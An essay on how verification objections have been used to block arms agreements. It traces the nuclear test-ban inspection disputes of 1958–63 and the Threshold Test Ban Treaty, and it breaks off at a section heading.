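# "It Cannot Be Verified": Verification Objections as a Way of Blocking Arms Agreements

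## What it means to verify an arms agreement, and who can refuse one

An arms agreement is a promise between states to limit a weapon, give it up, or stop a related activity such as testing. Most major agreements since the 1970s include some way for each party to check that the others are keeping the promise, such as exchanges of data, visits by inspectors, or commitments not to hide things from satellites. A government or legislator may refuse an agreement on the ground that nobody could detect cheating well enough, a claim known as a verification objection. US senators made this objection in 1999 to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear explosions. The US government made it in 2001 to a draft protocol to the treaty banning biological weapons, and since 2025 it has come up again in arguments about agreements on advanced AI.

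Governments have disagreed about verification since the start of nuclear diplomacy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed an international authority over atomic energy and insisted that its controls be working before his country gave up its bombs. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed a ban first, then measures to make sure that everyone observed it. In *The politics of verification* (1985), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass of Hampshire College wrote that he thought both governments believed what they said. The Americans saw a promise without control as an empty gesture, and the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as espionage. Krass's larger point was that by 1985 technical capability was far ahead of political will. Monitoring problems stay solved once engineers solve them,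 whereas détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight.

### Evidence, judgment and accusation

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the other side is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is keeping the agreement. Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, used without entering the other side's territory. On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a state's territory, is more intrusive.

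Several US–Soviet treaties of the 1970s rely on "national technical means", but none of them defines the term, as Krass pointed out in another chapter of his book, SIPRI's *Technology and politics*. US officials did not want to list their secret sensors for Moscow, and the usual American explanation is that Moscow did not want to recognise US listening posts in third countries.

Once verification has found something, people still have to decide whether to call it a breach and what to do about it. The radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is an example. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but this one stood hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced inland. The United States found it about 18 months late because analysts had not been looking in that region, according to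 *The Verification Issue* (1987), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Opinions differed on what followed from the discovery. The Heritage paper counted the radar among the militarily significant violations. Gerard Smith, who had led the US delegation at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), said the violations that the Reagan administration was alleging in the early 1980s did not alter the balance of power. The two governments had a joint commission for settling such questions. Antonia Chayes, an Air Force official under President Carter, later had access to its classified minutes. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006) recalled that the meetings of the Reagan years involved little cooperation and much finger-pointing.

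Sceptics of arms control complain of the opposite failing. NIPP (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research group, argues that Washington hesitates to accuse anyone because an accusation endangers the negotiating process, and so keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. If this is right, better monitoring would not help much. The US strategist Fred Iklé had already asked, in the title of a 1961 article, what a government does after detecting a violation.

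### How much hidden cheating is tolerable

Governments have used three words for the standard that verification should meet, and the words have moved about more than the substance.

The strictest standard of verification is certainty. According to the Heritage Foundation, President Truman asked in 1950 for "foolproof" measures. Critics of SALT later defended this standard, and their best-known text is a so-called theorem by the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." In his SIPRI chapter, Krass dismisses this as a tautology. He also points out that evidence can prove a breach, but no amount of evidence can prove that there has been none. This matters for every later dispute, because a government that demands such proof has set a condition that nobody can meet.

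"Adequate" verification was the standard in the 1970s. By Krass's account, President Nixon used the phrase in his instructions to the SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress wrote it into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US body then responsible for such treaties. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" as less ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter it meant that US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, or that affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that this put the cheater in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice would bring no military advantage, and cheating large enough to bring one would be detected in time. One senator asked how Mrs Brown would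 feel about a husband who was "adequately faithful".

The Reagan administration went back to "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first head of the arms control agency, said it would seek timely detection of real threats and fewer ambiguous situations, and would not confine itself to limits that satellites could check. Krass saw this as a substantial tightening. But when the administration had to defend its own treaty, it gave nearly the old definition. In December 1987, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, spoke to the National Press Club about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. His text is in a file released as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. He conceded that the Soviets might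 hide a missile, but argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain bases for them without being noticed, so the missiles would not be a usable force.

Brown's and Nitze's positions do not seem to differ in principle. Both accept some undetected cheating, but they disagree about how much is harmless. One analysis that Krass cites calls people like Brown the "substantive" school. A "legalistic" school holds that small breaches matter because a state that tolerates them loses its credibility over large ones. This view requires much finer monitoring, which brings more false alarms. Katz's "metaphysical" school presumes guilt until innocence is proved.

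Seismologists can calculate the probability that a given network would detect an underground explosion of a given size, but deciding whether that probability is high enough still takes judgment. Someone concerned with detecting a violation might want 90 per cent, while someone concerned with deterring one might accept 30 per cent.

Krass also describes a case in which a state moves an agreed number of mobile missiles among a larger number of shelters and opens some at random for the other side's satellites. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters and the state opens 50. An honest state will show about 5 missiles and a state with 20 illegal extras about 6, but chance alone moves the count by 2 or so either way. A trusting analyst and a suspicious one will both find their view confirmed. Opening 500 shelters would make cheating easier to detect (about 50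 missiles against 60, with a scatter of about 5), but it would also reveal to the other side where half the missiles were until the state could move them.

Former negotiators still describe the aim in these terms. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) write of an "acceptable level of probability" that inspectors will catch inaccuracies, and they regard verification as political and negotiated as much as technical.

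### When no inspection suits both sides

The trouble with opening 500 shelters is general. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think it is the main reason why states have made so few arms agreements. In their model one state could arm in secret, and the other can watch it and, if alarmed, go to war or build weapons in reply. A deal saves both of them money and risk. The first state will keep the deal only if

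$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k$$

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, τ the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded, and S the value that the deal creates over having none. W is what the cheater could get once armed, V what it would get if the deal collapsed, k the cost of the programme, and δ the discount on future gains. The left side is the reward a cheater puts at risk, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. More monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so the deal fails below a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

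There is also a maximum level of inspection that a state will accept. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see stocks, weak points and the layout of bases. More access improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and beyond some level that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will not allow that much access. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will work. In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

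Britain between the wars fits the argument well. France wanted inspection of land and air forces because it could not otherwise be sure of Germany. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had fallen "to a dangerously low level", a condition acceptable only while other countries did not know of it. Ministers also worried that the French, who relied on a British guarantee against Germany, would find out how little Britain had to back it. The naval powers did limit large warships by treaty without inspections, because these ships took years to build, usually in the open.

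The same problem arose in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, with a worse outcome. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Senior US officials nevertheless read his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which he no longer had. Coe and Vaynman claim that Saddam would have let inspectors go anywhere if their visits had not endangered his rule. This goes too far, because they also report that the regime intended to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. That plan gave Saddam a reason to object to permanent inspectors in addition to his fear of being overthrown.

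The larger dispute is over domestic politics, which Krass and later the political scientist Nancy Gallagher treated as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block agreements only because the other side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy them, and that even a believer in nuclear superiority should want it at the lowest cost. This answer works for a hawk who wants assurance, but not for an official who wants the weapon whatever the other side does, or who expects to win the race and thinks the money well spent. Their model does show that a sincere objection can be one that no attainable inspection would meet. An objector's being impossible to satisfy is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the objection is a pretext.

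### Who can say no

How much a verification objection matters depends on who makes it. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. Opponents do not always need a vote to stop a treaty. The Senate never voted on SALT II, which was signed in 1979. Mayhew and colleagues attribute this to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while the Heritage Foundation gave doubts about verification a crucial role, and there is no roll call to settle the question.

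The rule also lets a minority demand concessions in return for its votes. Before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Senator Jesse Helms obtained 28 conditions. As Chayes describes them, one reserved a right to refuse challenge inspections on national security grounds. These are inspections demanded at short notice because another party suspects a breach. Another condition forbade inspectors to take samples out of the country. So the United States, which had wanted a highly intrusive treaty, accepted weaker inspections to win the senators' approval.

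Some international forums let a single government veto an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main standing body for negotiating global arms treaties, has 65 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text or prevent talks from starting. Supporters can instead take a finished text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, but its vote cannot oblige a state to join the treaty.

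Much refusal happens earlier, inside a government and out of public view. During the SALT talks, US agencies argued over their options in a committee called the Verification Panel. According to the Department of Defense's official history, Henry Kissinger chaired it, and the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the arms control agency all had seats. The history also says that Nixon allowed Senator Henry Jackson, whom it treats as the key figure in the matter, to choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks. A ministry in such a system has no formal veto, but it can insist on inspections that the other side will reject or, like the Admiralty in 1932, oppose inspections that the other side needs.

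### Why the objection suits an opponent

Opposing a treaty outright can be unpopular, because the opponent has to explain what is wrong with restraint. In a poll taken just after the 1980 US election, reported in Krass's SIPRI chapter, 90 per cent of respondents favoured continued arms talks with Moscow, and about half of those in favour also thought the Soviets probably would not keep their side of the bargain. A politician who says he supports arms control, but not a treaty that cannot be verified, agrees with both opinions, and his objection sounds like a technical finding. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) puts the question of whether adversaries want to negotiate at all ahead of the question of how they could prove compliance. A politician who objects on verification grounds can avoid the first question and discuss only the second.

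Governments have used verification objections this way against each other. During SALT I, the United States was developing missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. Smith, its chief negotiator, later wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed to ban them, and that the president must have known the condition had little chance of being accepted. Krass adds that the Soviet preference for sweeping agreements in principle could hide insincerity just as well.

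Secrecy makes it hard to correct people who object that an agreement cannot be verified. In *Politics of verification*, a journal article published the same year, Krass observed that supporters of treaties boasted of cameras able to read Soviet licence plates, while opponents recited long lists of violations. He thought both sides were exaggerating, but nearly all the relevant information was secret, so the public had few facts to judge by and the issue was easy to manipulate. The CIA file containing Nitze's speech also includes a newspaper cutting from February 1988, when the INF Treaty was before the Senate. Citing unnamed sources, it reports that the defence secretary had asked the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet missile force. Ordinary readers could not have found out whether the report was true or which estimate was better.

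The secrecy hurts a treaty's defenders more, because they have to show that detection works and cannot do so without revealing how. US officials refused for years to discuss their satellite photography, until Carter admitted in 1978 that it existed. He did not go on to release pictures that might have helped SALT II through the Senate, which Krass, in the other SIPRI chapter, blames on the intelligence agencies' resistance. Without the pictures, the treaty's supporters had to ask the public to trust the agencies' account of what the satellites could see.

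## The dispute over on-site inspections in the test-ban talks, 1958–1963

When the first test-ban talks began, there was hardly any evidence, secret or public, about hidden tests. By the summer of 1958 there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a US test called Rainier, held in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield, or energy released, was equivalent to 1.7 kilotons of TNT. Seismologists had to use data from that one shot, earthquakes and small chemical explosions to work out how to police an underground ban.

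Fallout had created the public demand for a ban. In 1954 a US hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Testing underground contained the fallout but also hid the test from nearly everyone except seismologists. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected the underground test Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, the AEC raised the figure to about 2,300 miles (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*; a CTBT is a comprehensive test ban treaty).

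### The experts' network

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would settle the details, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Moscow therefore sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its scientists, while the State Department sent three junior observers.

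The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August and agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. For deep underground tests, only seismic waves would help, and the experts accepted just one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downward at some stations at least. One clear downward first movement therefore ruled out an explosion, but a weak event, or one that few stations recorded, remained unidentified. Western delegates would not rely on stations run by the host country, because a technician could make a downward movement appear upward, or the reverse, by switching a few wires.

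The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The American physicists Richard Latter, of the RAND Corporation, and Harold Brown, of the Livermore weapons laboratory (who later defended "adequate" verification as defence secretary), calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. Sir William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan. The five-kiloton threshold resulted from this compromise over the number of posts, and nobody had shown that smaller tests were harmless.

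Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent, where, according to the CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban*, they might collect samples and examine them for radioactive debris. The Soviets expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, but the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts did not resolve this disagreement.

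### Hardtack and the big hole

In October 1958, just before a moratorium on testing began, the United States conducted the Hardtack II tests. Only two of the eight underground shots gave seismic data good enough to judge the Geneva monitoring network. From these, American seismologists concluded that the network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the true figure turned out to be approximately zero.

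Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated what a network could detect, and used a formula that made explosions seem quieter than they were:

$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

Here *m* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons, so magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later tests put the yield for that magnitude at about 10 kilotons in similar Nevada rock. All three errors made a ban look harder to monitor, but a sincere scientist with two usable shots could have made them. The Soviet delegates' first objection, that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismograph, was weak. Their objection to the averages was stronger, because these included stations 1,000 to 2,000 km from the shots, where the structure of the Earth weakens the signal.

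Early in 1959 Albert Latter, Richard's brother and also at RAND, put forward a second argument, later known as decoupling. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Latter calculated that this might shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

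Latter had recently published a book with Edward Teller, *Our Nuclear Future*, which defended continued testing. Teller, the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence of Livermore had also been promoting a "clean" bomb with little fallout, which would have removed the main public reason for a ban. Teller complained that the Geneva experts had ignored deliberate evasion, and that a bootlegger has the advantage over the police.

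Decoupling cannot be explained by its inventor's politics, though. Hans Bethe, who had chaired a government panel that found that a ban had large political advantages and small risks, presented the theory in Geneva with Latter. He recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, since the theory implied that Washington thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They eventually accepted that the theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

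The dispute was then over how much a cavity would reduce an explosion's seismic signal. A US panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction more likely than a 300-fold one. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the theory but gave a factor below 300, although Romney was still giving Congress a figure of 200 in March 1963. A US project to prepare a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons was budgeted at $3.2 million and scheduled to take a year. By 1965 it had spent more than that, and construction of the cavity had not started. The project also did not have to be kept secret, as a Soviet one would.

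More inspections would have done little to detect decoupled tests. Inspectors would go where seismometers had recorded something suspicious, and a well-decoupled test might leave nothing to record. A senator worried mainly about decoupling therefore had little reason to prefer seven inspections to three. More stations, closer together, would have helped, and Berkner's panel recommended unmanned ones 170 km apart in seismic areas.

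### From a percentage to a quota

Eisenhower first responded, in April 1959, by offering to ban only the tests that both sides could police, those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev rejected the offer. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests too, but only above seismic magnitude 4.75, and to inspect about 30 per cent of the unidentified seismic events above that size. US officials thought this would mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union and would deter cheating. In March the Soviets accepted the magnitude limit, on condition of a moratorium on smaller tests, but offered no inspection quota. They held that the number of inspections was a political question.

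Once there was a number, both governments began to bargain over it.

| Date | US demand, inspections a year | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | no new figure | none |

The American retreat was partly due to better seismology. A research programme called Vela, which grew out of the Berkner report, found that earlier estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes, extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936, had been far too high. The estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40. But after a 1961 US test in New Mexico, called Gnome, seismologists put the explosion about 130 km underground when it had been at 350 metres, so they would have classed it as an earthquake. Their estimate of its location was also too inaccurate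 for an inspection under the rules Moscow was proposing.

When the Soviet Union again offered three inspections in December 1962, the two sides disagreed over what number the United States had suggested. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Arthur Dean, the US negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and that he had hoped for a matching move from the old Soviet figure of two or three. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, later said that a Soviet diplomat had checked the figure with Dean's aide after the meeting of 7 November and had himself repeated "eight to ten" (State Department, *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*).

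Foster was defending his own side, but the Soviet grievance did not depend on Dean alone. In January 1963 the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko claimed that Washington had promised that accepting the principle of inspection would remove all difficulties, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31, among U.S.S.R., U.K. and U.S. Interlocutors*. If Khrushchev believed that, he had made his concession and then learned that Washington wanted more.

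### What the inspectors could have seen

Khrushchev objected to foreign monitoring in general before he objected to any particular number of inspections. The State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24* reports that in May 1961 he told the US ambassador that control posts would be merely spying organisations, but that he would accept any controls under general disarmament. Tsarapkin, quoted in the SIPRI study, expressed the objection by saying that the two sides were arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

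The fullest statement of the Soviet position is a long paper that Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin handed to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, in April 1963. The State Department published it as *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador*. The ministry called two or three inspections "a substantial maximum" and asked why Moscow should let the Americans spy on Soviet territory as a reward for signing a treaty that was in both sides' interest. It objected that only the strong make such demands of the weak, and that the Soviet Union was no weaker than the United States. It also claimed that each country's own instruments could confirm any nuclear explosion, and that the Americans had detected and immediately announced every Soviet test.

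The technical claim was wrong, and Soviet officials knew it was at least overstated. Western stations had recorded the first Soviet underground test, in October 1961, but it did not appear widely in lists of tests until the 1980s. In August 1962, Kuznetsov implied to the Americans that some events would go unidentified every year. He said the inspection problem was "entirely political" and urged Washington to accept a small risk, according to the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*.

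The Soviet fear of spying was better founded. The SIPRI study cites documents showing that in the mid-1950s the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate lists of targets. Eisenhower then sent U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory until one was shot down in 1960. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's talks. The Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States and so had reason to hide their locations, but US satellites had begun photographing the country in 1960, and no inspection rule would stop them.

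Inspectors checking earthquakes would mostly have gone to areas with few important military sites. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out in June 1963 that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and the Kamchatka peninsula, in the far east. According to his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, the Kuriles had no military sites of importance, and Kamchatka had only a missile impact area north of most of the earthquakes and a naval base that the parties could exclude by name. Kennedy had also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site.

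Kennedy would not confine inspectors to earthquake zones, however. He told Khrushchev that an unexplained tremor where earthquakes were rare would be the most suspicious kind, and conceded that it might coincide with the site of a sensitive defence installation. That left a small but real risk to Soviet secrets, in perhaps one visit in several years. Moscow did not try to reduce this risk through negotiation, but Wiesner noted that Washington had not followed up its own hints about the seismic zones with a specific proposal either.

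### Whether seismology separated three from seven

In a joint letter of April 1963, Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections came from "two different lines of reasoning" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article drawing lessons for agreements on AI, Daley writes that neither number came from a seismologist and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

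This is plainly right for the Soviet number, since Moscow said so. The American number is more complicated. The 1960 rule called for inspecting 30 per cent of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, so twenty inspections implied about 67 such events a year. By August 1962 the Vela data had reduced that count to between 10 and 15. The same rule would then have required only three to five inspections, close to what Khrushchev offered that December.

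By then, though, the United States had dropped the magnitude limit and wanted to ban all underground tests, so smaller events also counted. In February 1963 Foster told John McCone, the director of the CIA, to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, perhaps half of which intelligence could explain. Thirty per cent of the remaining 20 to 25 is six to eight. McCone's note of the talk, the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), gives US policy as ten inspections and Foster's own opinion as six but doesn't explain how either number was reached, so the match with seven may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that the same rule could support either side's number, depending on which tremors were counted.

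A simple calculation gives an estimate of how much four extra inspections would have helped. Suppose that 25 events a year remain unexplained, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random. Three inspections would reach at least one test about 50 per cent of the time, and seven would do so about 84 per cent of the time. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 12 and 28 per cent. Real inspectors would improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but the odds would fall whenever they visited the right place and found nothing. Foster's staff thought the Soviets could get away with one test, or maybe a few, below the detection threshold, but that a meaningful series would be open to discovery. By that standard, three inspections already posed a serious risk to a cheater, and seven posed a noticeably greater one. Seismic evidence could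 not determine whether the difference justified losing the treaty.

Wiesner reported that the U.S. administration had considered falling back to five or six inspections a year. He proposed accepting Khrushchev's figure of three a year for the whole country and adding two a year for the Kuriles, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as a single quota of five. Over five years, this would allow 15 inspections countrywide and 10 more in the Kuriles, with a ceiling for any one year. The joint letter of April had already raised the idea of a quota covering several years, without giving a figure. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited sources who believed the offer was 30 inspections over seven years.

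The governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections and said the rest would follow easily. Washington wanted to start with how inspections would work, since a quota would be useless if the host could obstruct each visit. Gnome had shown that this worry was reasonable. Yet Wiesner complained in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the United States had no clear position on many of these issues and might look as if it did not want a treaty.

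### The Senate and the laboratories

Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and according to Glenn Seaborg, his AEC chairman, he wanted more than that so the treaty would start with strong support. On 31 January 1963, the day the private talks in the United States broke down, Teller told a group of influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. A Republican committee on testing, chaired by Congressman Craig Hosmer, produced much of the criticism, and in March the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on verification. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban would apparently have lacked the votes even if the negotiators had found a number of inspections the Soviets could accept.

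Robert Kennedy put this difficulty to Dobrynin, adding that his brother did not want to be a second Woodrow Wilson, whose League of Nations treaty the Senate had rejected. In the April paper, Moscow replied that it could not adjust its position in April to suit a senator from Connecticut and in May to suit a senator from Arizona, presumably Thomas Dodd and Barry Goldwater. In *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, Kennedy records that he handed the paper back as insulting, though he summarised it for the president. The complaint still identified a weakness in the American position, because an inspection quota that has to satisfy senators can rise or fall with their mood, and the other side cannot tell what will be enough.

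The laboratories had a plainer interest in continuing to test. Livermore believed it had shown that a fusion bomb, a new kind of weapon, was feasible, and McCone noted that it would take six or eight more tests to turn the device into a weapon of even limited effectiveness. Foster confirmed that the treaty would forbid those tests. McCone, who had run the AEC under Eisenhower, concluded that the ban would stop American weapons improvement with no guarantee that the Soviets would stop too, and that France and China would be outside it. Inspections could have addressed the doubt about Soviet compliance, but they had no bearing on the loss of American tests or on France and China.

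Such doubts were easier to raise because the Soviet Union had ended the moratorium in September 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time. A US panel under Bethe judged that much of the preliminary research was done during the three-year pause. Inspectors visiting earthquake sites would have seen none of it.

### A treaty without inspectors

By the spring of 1963 even the Soviet offer of three inspections was in doubt. The US and British ambassadors saw Khrushchev together in April, but their records of the meeting differed. The State Department's *Telegram 2727 from Moscow, April 25* shows that the American notes had him saying he could agree only on the basis of no inspections, and that the British ambassador asked to have the sentence deleted. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without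 his usual demand for a moratorium on underground tests. When the US envoy Averell Harriman reached Moscow in the middle of the month, Khrushchev told him that the Soviets would not agree "even to one single inspection", according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, which left no quota for Wiesner's formula to adjust.

Harriman tried briefly for a comprehensive ban and then accepted the partial one. The negotiators finished the text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It contains no verification measures, so each party would rely on national technical means.

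The usual explanation for leaving out underground tests, that nobody could monitor them well enough, is true but incomplete. Richards and Zavales think this belief did much to prevent a comprehensive treaty at a time when the leaders on both sides apparently wanted one. They add that seismologists reached the capability Washington had asked for by the late 1960s, without the Geneva network. But the United States did not apply the same standard to every kind of test. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, found that tests in outer space would be difficult to detect, and the United States accepted a ban on those with no inspections. Tests in space mattered less to the laboratories than tests in Nevada, and a ban on atmospheric tests answered the public alarm about fallout.

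Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that rival states have real trouble designing inspections both can accept, and that people who do not want a treaty deliberately make this harder. On the American side, inspection was a decisive objection for Foster and Wiesner, who would have changed their position if Moscow had met it and were willing to meet Moscow most of the way. For Teller it looks more like a pretext, since he wanted testing to continue and could cite decoupling against any inspection quota.

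Khrushchev's motives are harder to determine. Wiesner could not tell whether Khrushchev did not want a ban, was driving a hard bargain, or could not accept more than three inspections for internal reasons. Kennedy told the German chancellor in June 1963 that he thought Khrushchev's real problem was that he could not bring the Chinese along, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*. A month later Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, also gave the most weight to the quarrel with China, but as the reason Khrushchev wanted a test ban at that moment. On Harriman's reading, a partial ban served that purpose without requiring Khrushchev to accept inspectors. It also let both weapons programmes continue testing underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests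 over the next three decades.

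## How measurement error became an accusation of cheating: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974–1990

After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could still test weapons of any size underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, limited these tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both men had hoped for an agreement on strategic weapons, but neither government had settled its own position, and they wanted the summit to produce some agreement. The negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a recollection in the Russian journal *Security Index*, they printed it on treaty paper with a blank for the yield limit.

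The treaty's limit of 150 kilotons did not come from seismologists. The US arms control agency, then headed by Fred Iklé, recommended 75, according to Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993) in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets had replied, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150, because he had learned overnight that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would not accept less. Stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor any of the three limits, and van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose the highest because it interfered least with the US weapons programme. A limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviets could hold theirs on Novaya Zemlya, an isolated Arctic island.

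Paine and van der Vink both favoured a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and van der Vink for a consortium of university seismologists. Van der Vink directed the 1988 congressional study on which much of their argument rests, so the two works do not independently corroborate each other. Both authors quote their opponents at length, but their judgments of motive need checking against the other side's case.

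The limit took effect only in April 1976, to leave time for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Meanwhile both sides could test their next generation of warheads at full power, and some US tests were two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 the director of the Livermore laboratory told senators that these tests had given his staff enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. He assumed the Soviets had done the same, which would have left them with less to gain by cheating.

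The negotiators also allowed for accidents, because nobody can predict a yield exactly. In an understanding known as the "whoops" clause, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in 1976, but they were not ratified until 1990. Carter withdrew them because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the threshold treaty that would block the broader one. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits and insisted that the Senate approve the old treaties, with better verification, before anyone discussed new ones. Both countries said they were observing the limit throughout. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, with no agreed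 way of determining the size of any of them.

### From a seismic wave to a yield

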